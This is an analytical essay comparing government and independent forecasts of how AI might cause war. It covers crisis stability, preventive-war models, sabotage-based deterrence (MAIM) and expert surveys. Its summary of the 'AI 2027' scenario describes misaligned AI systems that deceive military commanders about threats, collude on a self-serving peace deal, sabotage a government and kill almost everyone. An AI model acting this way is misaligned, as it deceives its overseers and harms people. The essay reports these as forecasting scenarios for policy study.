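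The ministry gives its most serious warning in a passage about the usefulness of drones. It says that swarms, AI decision aids and autonomous weapons "could overmatch human control over pre-conflict escalation management", which means leaders might lose control of a crisis before war starts. AI would then be a cause of escalation and almost an actor, though without goals of its own. The ministry doesn't say how people designing future forces should respond.

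Two of the ministry's "probable bets" have opposite implications for the risk of war. In one, growing threats push states to extend their alliances, which reduces the risk of conflict. In the other, states defend themselves alone and put up trade barriers, which leads to "aggressive conflict". Both can be common among the five imagined worlds, so the method is consistent, but a planner can't use these bets to judge how likely war is. The ministry is more definite about whether states will restrain themselves. It considers ambiguous arms races in new technology a good bet, and gives a low probability to a future in which states respect international law and agree norms for new technology.

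### *Global Strategic Trends*: a great war without AI

The causes of conflict are covered in the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*, which has 456 pages according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK explores possible future where Russia wins, China leads* (2024). Most of its section on AI is about civilian matters such as medicine, jobs, biased algorithms and film actors. Although the study is meant to last until 2055, its description of AI that can write its own code as a plausible development "in the longer term" was out of date within two years.

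The ministry now considers a full-scale war with worldwide effects plausible, mostly for reasons that also applied in 1914. Rising military spending is changing the balance of power. In extreme scenarios, alliances could come to resemble those before the First World War, with smaller partners drawing great powers into war. The nuclear order is also becoming more crowded. The ministry cites an American assessment that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, and fears that states with different ideas about managing escalation could accidentally start a limited nuclear exchange.

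AI could add to these dangers by producing convincing fake news that inflames public opinion during a crisis and makes it harder for governments to calm things down. Cyberattacks could do damage "of existential proportions", particularly if AI lets attackers do more. Countries with shrinking populations may turn to autonomous weapons because they have fewer young people to recruit. The ministry expects governments to make different choices about such weapons, and thinks the effect on the military balance could add to instability. It doesn't consider whether a government that risks machines instead of soldiers would be more willing to fight.

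One of the five worlds contains a great war. In its shorter summary of the study, the Ministry of Defence describes crises in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and elsewhere that intensify competition over resources, influence and values. Trade breaks up into regional blocs, and weapons of mass effect spread. Rivalry over influence in the Global South then becomes "a devastating regional conflict with global ramifications". Afterwards, states can't agree on a common approach, and they retreat from the world economy.

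AI appears neither in this sequence nor among its nine warning signs, which include failed arms control talks, trade wars and weapons in space. The closest link is indirect, since the full study treats cyberattacks as a possible new weapon of mass effect. The ministry doesn't explain why the war stays regional, though it asks whether nuclear weapons would still deter in such a world. In this study, AI is a tool and a source of trouble in a crisis. It contributes to the causes of war mainly through the contest for technological advantage, which the ministry expects to be central to rivalry between the powers.

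### Four American futures and no great-power war

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Global Futures Report* (2023) also has a horizon of 2040, but it keeps its four futures separate, whereas the British planners merged theirs. Air Force staff used a method from the Hawaii Research Center for Future Studies, based on the assumption that a trend can continue, leap ahead, meet a limit or break down. They worked out how each future would affect military functions such as firing weapons, protecting bases and commanding troops. The report's views are the authors' own, not official positions.

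| Future | The great powers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Continued Growth | They fight through proxies. The cost of escalation deters direct war. | Finds targets and proposes plans. A UN treaty requires people in or on the loop when the military uses force. |
| Transformational | Two blocs face each other as in the Cold War, with weapons in orbit and covert attacks. | Selects targets within seconds. Some systems need little human authority. |
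| Constrained | After a partial Chinese blockade of the South China Sea in 2028, they settle into a stalemate at sea. | Attacks Western networks. The United States limits its automated defences to protect civilians, and its rivals do not. |
| Collapse | China and the United States avoid open war. Disasters and internal divisions weaken governments. | Fills the world with fakes, so that commanders can't trust their data. |

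The great powers don't fight an open war in any of these futures, even though the study is about how to fight one. The U.S. Air Force credits deterrence in most cases. That explanation is most plausible in "Continued Growth", where the weapons resemble today's, and least plausible in "Transformational", where strikes from space cut the time between launch and impact from minutes to seconds and the "threat of first use looms large". This is the most direct description of a collapse of crisis stability in these military studies. Weapons in orbit cause the collapse, although AI makes them more dangerous by choosing targets quickly.

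Cyber operations in the same future run so fast that commanders can hardly change them once they have begun. Lawyers and wargamers therefore do their work beforehand, as programmers would with the American commissioners' "tripwires". A commander who learns something new during an operation may be unable to use it.

In "Collapse", commanders have such poor information and communications that states avoid large campaigns for fear of bungling them. The British ministry, by contrast, expects distrust of AI to cause premature reactions. Both could be right, because doubt tends to restrain a government that is considering an attack but may rush one that thinks it is about to be attacked.

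The Air Force staff call AI a "force multiplier" and treat it as a tool in all four futures. They write that competition over advanced computing could change the global balance of power, but they don't present this as a cause of war. The autonomous systems in "Transformational" are close to being actors because they choose what to hit, but they act for the state that owns them.

### Why planners leave the causes to others

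The Ministry of Defence doesn't explain at length why it leaves out the causes of war, but its method implies a justification. The ministry starts *Global Strategic Trends* from the premise that nobody can predict the future, and it points out that new equipment usually takes a long time to develop and buy. Designers therefore have to commit to a design long before anyone knows which war, if any, will come. If a force would cope in all five worlds, its designers don't need to know which one will arrive. Constitutionally, too, elected ministers decide whether Britain goes to war, and the armed forces have to be ready whatever the reason. The National Intelligence Council also left causes out of its battlefield paper.

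This is a good justification for ammunition stocks, field hospitals and most air defences, which a country would need in any war. It is weaker for weapons that affect whether a war happens, because a state that prepares for a very fast war gives its rival a reason to fear one, which can make war more likely.

In a simple model, a leader in a crisis thinks there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first means a war with a loss of *F*. Waiting brings no loss if no attack comes, and a loss of *S* if one does. The expected loss from waiting is *pS*, so striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

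With invented values of 60 for *F* and 80 for *S*, the leader would need to be more than 75% sure of an attack before striking. Suppose the enemy then buys weapons that could destroy most of the leader's forces in the first few minutes, which raises *S* to 240. The leader would now strike at anything above 25%, even though neither side has become more aggressive and the evidence of an attack is no better. If the leader buys similar weapons, a first strike would destroy more of what the enemy could use to hit back, so *F* may fall too, which would lower the threshold further.

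The planners have noticed parts of this problem. Like the National Intelligence Council, the Ministry of Defence expects hypersonic weapons to favour the attacker. It accepts that this could affect leaders' calculations, but doesn't work out how. Its treatment of nuclear deterrence is also incomplete. It expects nuclear states to keep an assured ability to retaliate, but also expects the seas to become "more visible and transparent than ever before". This could threaten Britain's own ability to retaliate, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. Both expectations might hold if detecting a submarine in deep water stays much harder than tracking a ship, but the ministry doesn't say whether it expects this, which a force designer would need to know.

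Much of the planners' advice makes a first strike less attractive, which is the best reply to the objection. Dispersed units, underground shelters, spare equipment and better defences reduce what an attacker could destroy at the start. In the model they bring *S* back down towards *F*, which makes it safer for a leader to wait. The ministry even describes a form of deterrence based on having so many resilient and redundant systems that an attack would achieve little. The American planners disperse their aircraft in "Continued Growth" for a similar reason, to keep a credible force after an attack.

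Once AI is involved, though, dispersal also increases the risk of accidental escalation. A scattered unit that can fight without orders is hard to disarm, which reduces the pressure to strike first, but it is also hard to stop. If its communications fail during a crisis, it may act on outdated information while the two governments are negotiating. A designer could limit this risk by letting isolated units defend themselves but not attack, though this would make them less useful in a real war.

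Planners could also reply that refusing to build fast forces doesn't help if the other side builds them. In the model, a country that stays slow and exposed has a high *S* of its own and becomes the nervous party. This is a fair objection to one side holding back alone, so the remedy probably has to include agreements between rivals. In *Global Strategic Trends*, the Ministry of Defence notes that the Cold War powers invested in arms control and lines of communication as well as weapons, and calls a new system for managing several nuclear rivals "urgently overdue". The ministry also suggests that future arms control might deal with the quality and effects of weapons more than their number.

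Diplomats would negotiate such a system, but force designers decide what there is to negotiate about. None of the bets in *Future Operating Environments 2040* involves considering how a new weapon would look to a frightened opponent. Designers could add that test without predicting the cause of any war, by asking whether each design would raise or lower the other side's *S*.

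## Nongovernmental forecasters: the AI lead itself becomes a reason for war

Several forecasters outside government start with what might cause a war, a question military planners mostly leave to others. These forecasters think a state losing the race to build the most capable AI may decide its rival's lead is dangerous enough to fight over.

Two works make this case at length, one through a story with dated events and the other through a theory of deterrence. In both, the main rivals are the United States and China, which compete for the most capable AI. In the story, AI systems also pursue their own goals. The Atlantic Council's surveys of experts also include dates and named rivals, but they give less support to the idea that the war would be fought over AI.

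### *AI 2027*: a theft, a failed sabotage and a bombing plan

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years almost month by month, combining the detail of a scenario with the dates of a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. The team aimed to be accurate, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

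A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, is about six months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging its companies' AI research and gathers its chips at a protected site beside a nuclear power plant. China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Some Chinese officials already discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to take away America's advantage in chips.

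In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, the numbers needed to run a copy. The American president orders cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the company's site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

By August AI systems do most AI research. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", a danger similar to the one in the British scenario "Take-Off". The White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

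DeepCent is only two months behind at this point, which would hardly matter in tanks or ships. But Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold, so each month the gap grows by 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in AI methods. China can't catch up by using more chips, because American companies have 70% of the world's computing power and China has 10%.

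A Chinese leader who believed these figures would expect China's position to worsen every month. The motive for war would be almost purely preventive, because the leader would fear what a later president, or the AI itself, might do with the lead.

The story splits in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

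In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because America is winning. Agent-4's successor then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries arm rapidly and remove people from decision-making. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the new weapons might include undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. Such drones would destroy crisis stability. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems arrange a peace deal that serves only themselves, and in 2030 the successor they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

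In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and loses its lead, but the government transfers other American companies' computing power to it. China now fears an "insurmountable lead" and considers war unless the United States agrees to slow down too. OpenBrain's new AI warns the president that racing on could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. He races on anyway, hoping that China won't fight, or that the two sides could make a deal before anyone used nuclear weapons. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty. The two countries enforce it by switching to chips that can only run an AI bound by its terms.

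The United States and China don't go to war in either ending, because AI systems that would rather bargain than fight make peace between them. Before the AI systems take over diplomacy, Chinese leaders have a strong motive for war and have been preparing to invade Taiwan. The scenario doesn't explain well why they hold back.

In the slowdown ending, the Chinese leaders' fears also turn out to be justified. In 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage the government's efforts to suppress protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes the Communist Party from power. A Chinese leader who had foreseen this would have rejected the treaty and might have preferred to fight in 2027, so the ending that was meant to be hopeful is also a good argument for preventive war.

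### What the authors have revised

The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. When the authors published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but that AGI would more likely than not come later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives later estimates. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gives AGI an even chance of having arrived, had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

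In April, however, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for when coding would be fully automated from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and two colleagues estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in the story.

The forecasters were less satisfied with their account of China. They had titled the mid-2026 section of their story "China Wakes Up", and they concluded that this had not yet happened. They admit they are not China experts, but they think they would have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects and made computing power a top priority.

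This matters more for the risk of war than a delay of a year or two in the technology. In *AI 2027*, the path to conflict depends on Chinese leaders regarding AI as the decisive contest and having built a site that American hackers can't damage. If they don't yet see AI that way, they have less reason to fight over an American lead, however fast the models improve. But they could change their minds quickly, and the main point of *AI 2027* is that a crisis may follow soon after they do.

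### Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence

*AI 2027* refers readers to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month earlier, which proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

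In 2021 Schmidt's commission told the United States to win the AI race. Four years later he helped write a paper in which a state that tries to win outright can expect its rivals to attack the project. The two positions are compatible, because a country can want better AI than its rivals without trying to build superintelligence. But rivals may not be able to tell from a country's data centres which of the two it is pursuing.

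The Center for AI Safety lays out the reasoning in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*. It comes down to five steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
2. If the state keeps control, it could undermine the security of its rivals.
3. If the state loses control, the system could undermine the security of every state.
4. Since both outcomes endanger the rivals, they would probably threaten to sabotage the project, or actually do it.
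5. The threat alone could be enough to stop the state from trying.

The first three steps are fairly secure. They require only that superintelligence *could* be used against a rival, because few governments would stake their survival on another's good intentions. The fourth step also requires that sabotage would probably work and would do the saboteur less harm than the danger it prevents. The methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They are preventive acts, like Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981, and the target state may treat the more violent ones as the start of a war.

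The fifth step is the most doubtful. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* cites critics at RAND and two other research institutes who argue that states would struggle to observe one another's progress, that nobody has drawn clear red lines, that sabotage could escalate, and that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence fails mainly over timing. A nuclear power whose submarines can survive an attack can safely wait, but a state that waits too long to sabotage a superintelligence may lose the ability to do anything about it.

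In a simple model, a government thinks a rival's project will succeed with probability *q* if left alone, and that this would cause the government a loss of *L*. Sabotage works with probability *w* and causes the government a loss of *C*, including any from retaliation.

- Doing nothing has an expected loss of *qL*.
- Sabotage has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *w*)*L* + *C*.

Sabotage looks better when *q* is greater than *C*/(*wL*). With invented values of 100 for *L*, 20 for *C* and 0.8 for *w*, the threshold is 25%. If the rival starts to disconnect its data centres from outside networks, *w* will fall to 0.4 and the threshold will rise to 50%. A government that puts *q* at 30% would rather wait for better intelligence, but a cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile by the time it had any, so it has a reason to attack now on weak evidence.

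If it waits and later becomes convinced that the project will succeed, bombing may be its only remaining option. Bombing might bring *w* back to 0.8 but raise *C* to 60, for a threshold of 75%. The Americans in *AI 2027* similarly ask for a bombing plan by August, after their cyberattacks fail in February.

Much depends on how well governments can estimate *q*, which is hard because most of the relevant progress is in software that satellites can't photograph. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, contains a debate over whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. MAIM gives some reason to worry about the ambiguous period, because a government might then bomb a project that was never going to succeed.

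Sabotage may also achieve little if several companies are close behind the leader. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's two main American competitors are a month behind it. A foreign government that destroyed the leading project would gain about a month, unless it attacked all three companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that governments would consider sabotage even if no one had written a theory about it, so the useful question is how to make the situation more stable. In their view, the right measures can turn the impulse to sabotage into a working system of deterrence.

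The first part of this reply is convincing, because critics can't remove the danger by rejecting the theory. But making deterrence depend on the stabilising measures is a large concession. Without them, the argument gives stronger reason to expect attacks than restraint. In *AI 2027*, the president authorises sabotage, which slows DeepCent down but doesn't persuade anyone to stop.

Kokotajlo's team has since proposed measures of this kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Kokotajlo explains how the two countries might enforce it. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which governments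 could declare and monitor. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two could build them in third countries, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal broke down, each could destroy the other's machines without killing anyone or bombing the other's territory.

The idea follows from the model, though it sounds eccentric. It makes sabotage easy and reliable for both sides, so neither has to strike early for fear of losing the chance, and neither would gain much by cheating. The main difficulty is getting the leading country to accept it, because its rival would gain the power to shut down the leader's most valuable industry.

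### Surveys and published odds

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, asks experts each year what they expect over the next decade. *Welcome to 2033*, by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, reported the first survey, which had 167 respondents. *Welcome to 2036* (2026), by Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, reported the latest, which had 447 respondents from 72 countries. About half were American citizens, and roughly three-quarters were men.

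More than 40% of respondents to the latest survey expect another world war within ten years, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. The share was 40% in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025). Expectations about Taiwan have changed more. 70% now think China will try to take the island by force within a decade, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that.

Of those who expect a world war, 43% think it will probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. That is about 17% of all respondents, so most of those who expect an attack on Taiwan don't expect it to set off a world war. Only 22% of respondents expect any state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years, so at least 18% must expect a world war in which no nuclear weapons are used.

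Respondents are more optimistic about AI. 58% expect AI to match or exceed people at any cognitive task by 2036, yet 56% think AI will be good for global affairs on balance, and only 32% think it will be bad. In their finding on world war, Aylward and colleagues sort the likely triggers by region and don't mention AI. Respondents could still believe that competition over AI, or over Taiwan's chip factories, would help cause a war in one of those regions. But nothing in the survey suggests that most of them see the AI race as the main danger.

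The headline figure is the share of respondents who expect a war, but it can also be misread as a 40% chance of war. The same yes-or-no answers are consistent with very different estimates of that chance. If the 40% who expect a war think it 55% likely and the rest think it 5% likely, the average is 25%. If the two groups think it 95% and 45% likely, the average is 65%.

Kokotajlo's team has published many probabilities for when AI will reach certain milestones, but its clearest figure on relations between the powers is the chance of a deal. According to 80,000 Hours, *AI 2040* gives something like its plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo includes a third world war among the five main problems with racing to superintelligence, because the balance of power could swing violently towards whichever country gets there first. He worries more about a few companies gaining too much power,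 and most about people losing control of AI. The remaining 80–95% therefore covers other outcomes as well as war, including futures like the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems kill almost everyone or America prevails without a fight.

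## Where official and nongovernmental accounts differ on the path to war

Official and nongovernmental authors both warn of arms races and miscalculation, but they differ on what would make a government fight. The table below compares the main documents on the five questions.

| Document | What starts the conflict | Who or what acts | How fast | Where it stops | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
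| "Orbits" (2017) | Bombings and mobilisation, then a misread signal | Leaders with AI advisers | Days | One nuclear explosion | None |
| *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | Miscalculation, or refusal to compromise | Leaders who delegate some decisions | Faster than today, with less warning | Possibly full-scale war, though not between the US and China in its scenarios | Risk likely to rise, no number |
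| NSCAI *Final Report* (2021) | A malfunction, a misread act or a clash between untested systems | Commanders and autonomous weapons | Seconds | Not specified | None |
| British AI scenarios written in 2023 | Incidents involving freely available AI | States | Years | "Emerging conflicts" between blocs | None |
| "Take-Off" (2026) | Fear of permanent disadvantage, automated miscalculation or an AI system's unintended act | States and a misaligned AI system | A few years for the race, machine speed in a crisis | An arms race without a war | None |
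| *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) | Old disputes, or machine activity that looks like an attack | Armed forces using AI | Seconds | Perhaps a long war involving NATO | Graded "bets", no numbers |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | One country's growing lead in AI | Governments, and later AI systems | Months | Sabotage and war plans, then a peace made by AI systems | Dates for AI progress, no odds of war |
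| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | A rival's attempt to build superintelligence | Governments | Not specified | Sabotage, possibly the bombing of data centres | Sabotage probable, no number |
| Atlantic Council survey (2026) | Regional disputes, most often around Taiwan | States | Within ten years | World war | Over 40% of respondents expect one |

None of these documents gives a probability that AI will cause a war. The Atlantic Council's figure covers world wars from any cause.

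Together, the accounts describe four routes by which AI could lead to war: misread signals, decisions at machine speed, fear of falling behind, and loss of control over the AI itself. Most accounts rely on more than one.

### Misread signals

Official authors rely heavily on this path to war. The National Intelligence Council used it in "Orbits", the Commission listed it among the dangers of autonomous weapons, and the Ministry of Defence extended it to civilian machines whose activity resembles preparation for war. *AI 2027* has a deliberate version, in which AI systems on both sides play up the threat from the other country.

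A misreading leads to war only under certain conditions. The two states must already be in a crisis, because in quieter times leaders usually ask questions before acting on a false alarm. The error must also overstate the threat. If software classified an invasion force as an exercise, the country would be unprepared but would have no reason to attack. And leaders must trust the software over their own officers, or have no officers left who would disagree with it.

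Users' trust in warning software may depend on how new it is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle in which people at first overestimate a new technology and stop looking for errors, then may later underestimate it. If so, the danger is greatest soon after armed forces adopt a system. That stage could last a long time for nuclear warning software, because designers have no large set of real attacks to train it on and users almost never see it tested by one.

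People also misread signals without software. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) points out that leaders in a crisis tend to see their own troop movements as reasonable and the other side's as hostile. Both sides can therefore escalate while each believes it is the more restrained. AI adds to this risk only if it makes more alarming mistakes than officers do, or if leaders trust it more than they trust officers. Official accounts mostly assume that one of these is true.

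### Machine-speed decisions

The Council, the Commission, the Ministry of Defence and the US Air Force all expect AI to speed up decisions in war, and the Government Office for Science repeats the point in "Take-Off". Speed can cause a war only if governments let machines make decisions that cross an important threshold, or let machines rush people into making them. A defence system that shoots down incoming missiles in seconds doesn't necessarily do either.

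*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains how the speed of a conventional war could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. A government may fear losing so quickly that it would have no time to decide carefully whether to use them. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or give lower-ranking commanders advance authority to fire. Time pressure also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements.

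The same article sets out the case against this route. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces carefully test systems whose failure would be disastrous, so it isn't obvious why they would automate the most dangerous decisions. The route is most plausible for states that doubt their ability to retaliate, such as those with small or exposed arsenals. AI could put more states in this position, for example by helping drones track their mobile launchers.

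Better warning systems may also help less than one would expect. Johnson uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's analogy that better brakes don't make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers go faster until they are as frightened as before. Governments with better AI warning systems might likewise take greater risks in a crisis.

### Fear of falling behind

Before 2026, official accounts left this route out almost entirely, while *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy* depend on it. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because states can't make binding promises.

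The theory behind that argument tries to explain why states fight when both would prefer some agreement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains that such an agreement always exists because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a rising state can't commit itself to future restraint, an explanation Powell develops from work by the political scientist James Fearon. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that both states would like a guarantee that the rising one won't exploit its strength later. Both also know that the guarantee would be worthless once that state was dominant.

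A two-period model shows when this leads to war. Two states divide a good worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining state would win with probability *q* today and *q′* tomorrow, and war costs it *c* in either period. In the model, the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can once it is stronger.

- Fighting today is worth 2*q* − *c* to the declining state.
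- The best possible peace is worth 1 + *q′* − *c*. The rising state can hand over everything today, but tomorrow it will give only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then.

The cost of war cancels, so the declining state fights if

*q* − *q′* > 1 − *q*.

The left side is the fall in its chance of winning, and the right side is the most that today's concessions can give it beyond what it would expect to win by fighting now.

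Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the declining state has an 80% chance of winning today. If that chance is about to fall to 20%, fighting is worth 1.5 and peace at most 1.1, so the state fights. If it is about to fall only to 70%, fighting is still worth 1.5 but peace can be worth 1.6, so the two sides can reach a deal. The state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall below 60%.

In *Global Trends 2040*, power shifts between the United States and China over about two decades. A government looking a few years ahead faces something like the fall to 70%, and its rival can offer a concession large enough to dissuade it from war. In *AI 2027*, the leader's advantage grows every month and might soon become permanent. A government that believed this would face something like the fall to 20%, and no concession its rival could make today would be enough.

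A model with only two periods makes the gradual case look safer than it is. If the stakes last for many years, one year of concessions is small compensation, and peace depends mainly on how much war would destroy. In Powell's version the stakes continue indefinitely, and war destroys a share *d* of them. A patient declining state fights if *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *D* is the fall in its chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, *D* must exceed 0.25, so a drop from 80% to 20% still means war and a drop from 80% to 70% still means peace. But leaders who added up decades of small losses might decide to fight.

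The two-period condition can hold only if *q* is above one half, even if *q′* is zero, so a rising state can always buy off a rival that would probably lose today, provided it concedes enough. If the rising state offers only half of today's stake, a rival whose chances of winning are about to fall from 40% to 10% does better by fighting. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American president refuses to concede anything.

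The state with the strongest motive for preventive war may be the one that is ahead and expects to lose its lead. Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion about AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The American sabotage in *AI 2027* fits this pattern better than the Chinese plans to invade Taiwan do.

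A 1953 letter quoted by Powell provides a partial precedent. In it, President Eisenhower considered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. The United States didn't attack, even though it could see its lead shrinking.

### What the model leaves out

Both governments in the model know who is ahead and by how much. In the debate published by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because she sees the ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competition rewards companies and governments for cutting corners on safety and security.

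The model only partly supports Kreps. Clear information prevents war if the declining state's chances are really falling from 80% to 70%. If they are falling to 20%, a government that learns this has more reason to attack. Powell makes a related point about 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Nobody can measure *q′*, so leaders have to act on a belief about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's usual procedures. According to the newsletter Import AI, other RAND research implies that fully informing leaders about powerful AI could make a preventive attack more likely.

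The model's most important omission is nuclear retaliation. Fearon, whose earlier work the model draws on, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. To disarm an opponent, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that it could never rehearse together. Even a perfect missile shield might not be enough, because an opponent could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

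In the model, nuclear weapons have two effects. They keep *q′* from collapsing, since even a rival with much better AI can't safely invade. They also make war so destructive that *c* no longer cancels out. Once *c* is larger than *q′*, the declining state would rather submit tomorrow than fight, so peace is worth at least the 1 it can receive today. If its chance of winning falls from 80% to 20%, fighting today is worth 1.6 − *c*, which is worse than peace if *c* is above 0.6. The losses from a nuclear war would surely exceed 60% of the value of almost anything two countries might dispute.

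Fearon's argument makes an all-out war over an AI lead look unlikely, as long as leaders share his confidence in nuclear deterrence. It is less reassuring about limited fighting, because he accepts that AGI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Johnson adds that leaders who trust nuclear weapons to prevent a major war may take more risks in minor ones, which can then escalate. Sabotage of a data centre could start such a conflict.

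Governments might also agree to slow the shift in power. If the declining state's chances are falling from 80% to 20%, no concession today would prevent war, but a deal that kept its chances at 60% or more tomorrow would. Such a deal would have to cover what determines future power, such as computing capacity or the pace of research. Powell discusses why such deals are difficult. When states negotiate over a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights, each concession leaves the other side better placed to demand more. A leading country might similarly fear that sharing its best chips would create the next leader.

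Verification is a further obstacle, as it was for a ban on autonomous weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House and RAND, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see economic secrets as well as military ones. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" whose standards would make military systems recognisable, perhaps by requiring distinct hardware. Such standards wouldn't slow the shift in power by themselves, but they might help governments see how large it was.

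A declining state can also protect its future position without its rival's consent, and it has less reason to fight if it expects to survive the rival's lead. RAND has proposed a strategy called "AGI Rideout", under which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

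### Loss of control over AI

Loss of control is central only to *AI 2027* and "Take-Off", and in both it is more an alternative to war than a cause of it. It requires a misaligned system with power over something important, and operators who miss or dismiss the problem. Those conditions are enough for a catastrophe, but a war between states needs a further step, which neither scenario includes. The AI systems in *AI 2027* make peace with one another, and nobody attacks in "Take-Off".

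Governments' fear that another state will lose control of its AI could lead to war more directly. Brundage suggests in the Perry World House and RAND collection that states should agree on safety standards for AI. In extreme cases, a coalition could back these standards with a credible threat of "security actions" against a state whose AI posed a clear and imminent danger. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have broken well-defined rules. That distinction might mean little to a nuclear power that had never accepted the rules. If the coalition were wrong about the danger, it might also start a war over an AI system that was under control.

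The same fear of losing control of AI could help keep the peace, since no government gains from AI that nobody controls. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. When Root adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse and misalignment, cooperation becomes possible. The leading country has no comparable reason to stop if its lead in AI threatens only its rival.

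### Where the authors really disagree

The accounts disagree about how suddenly power will shift, and about whether AI is a tool, a prize or an actor. Some of their other differences are matters of emphasis, since someone who worries about misread signals can also worry about an AI race.

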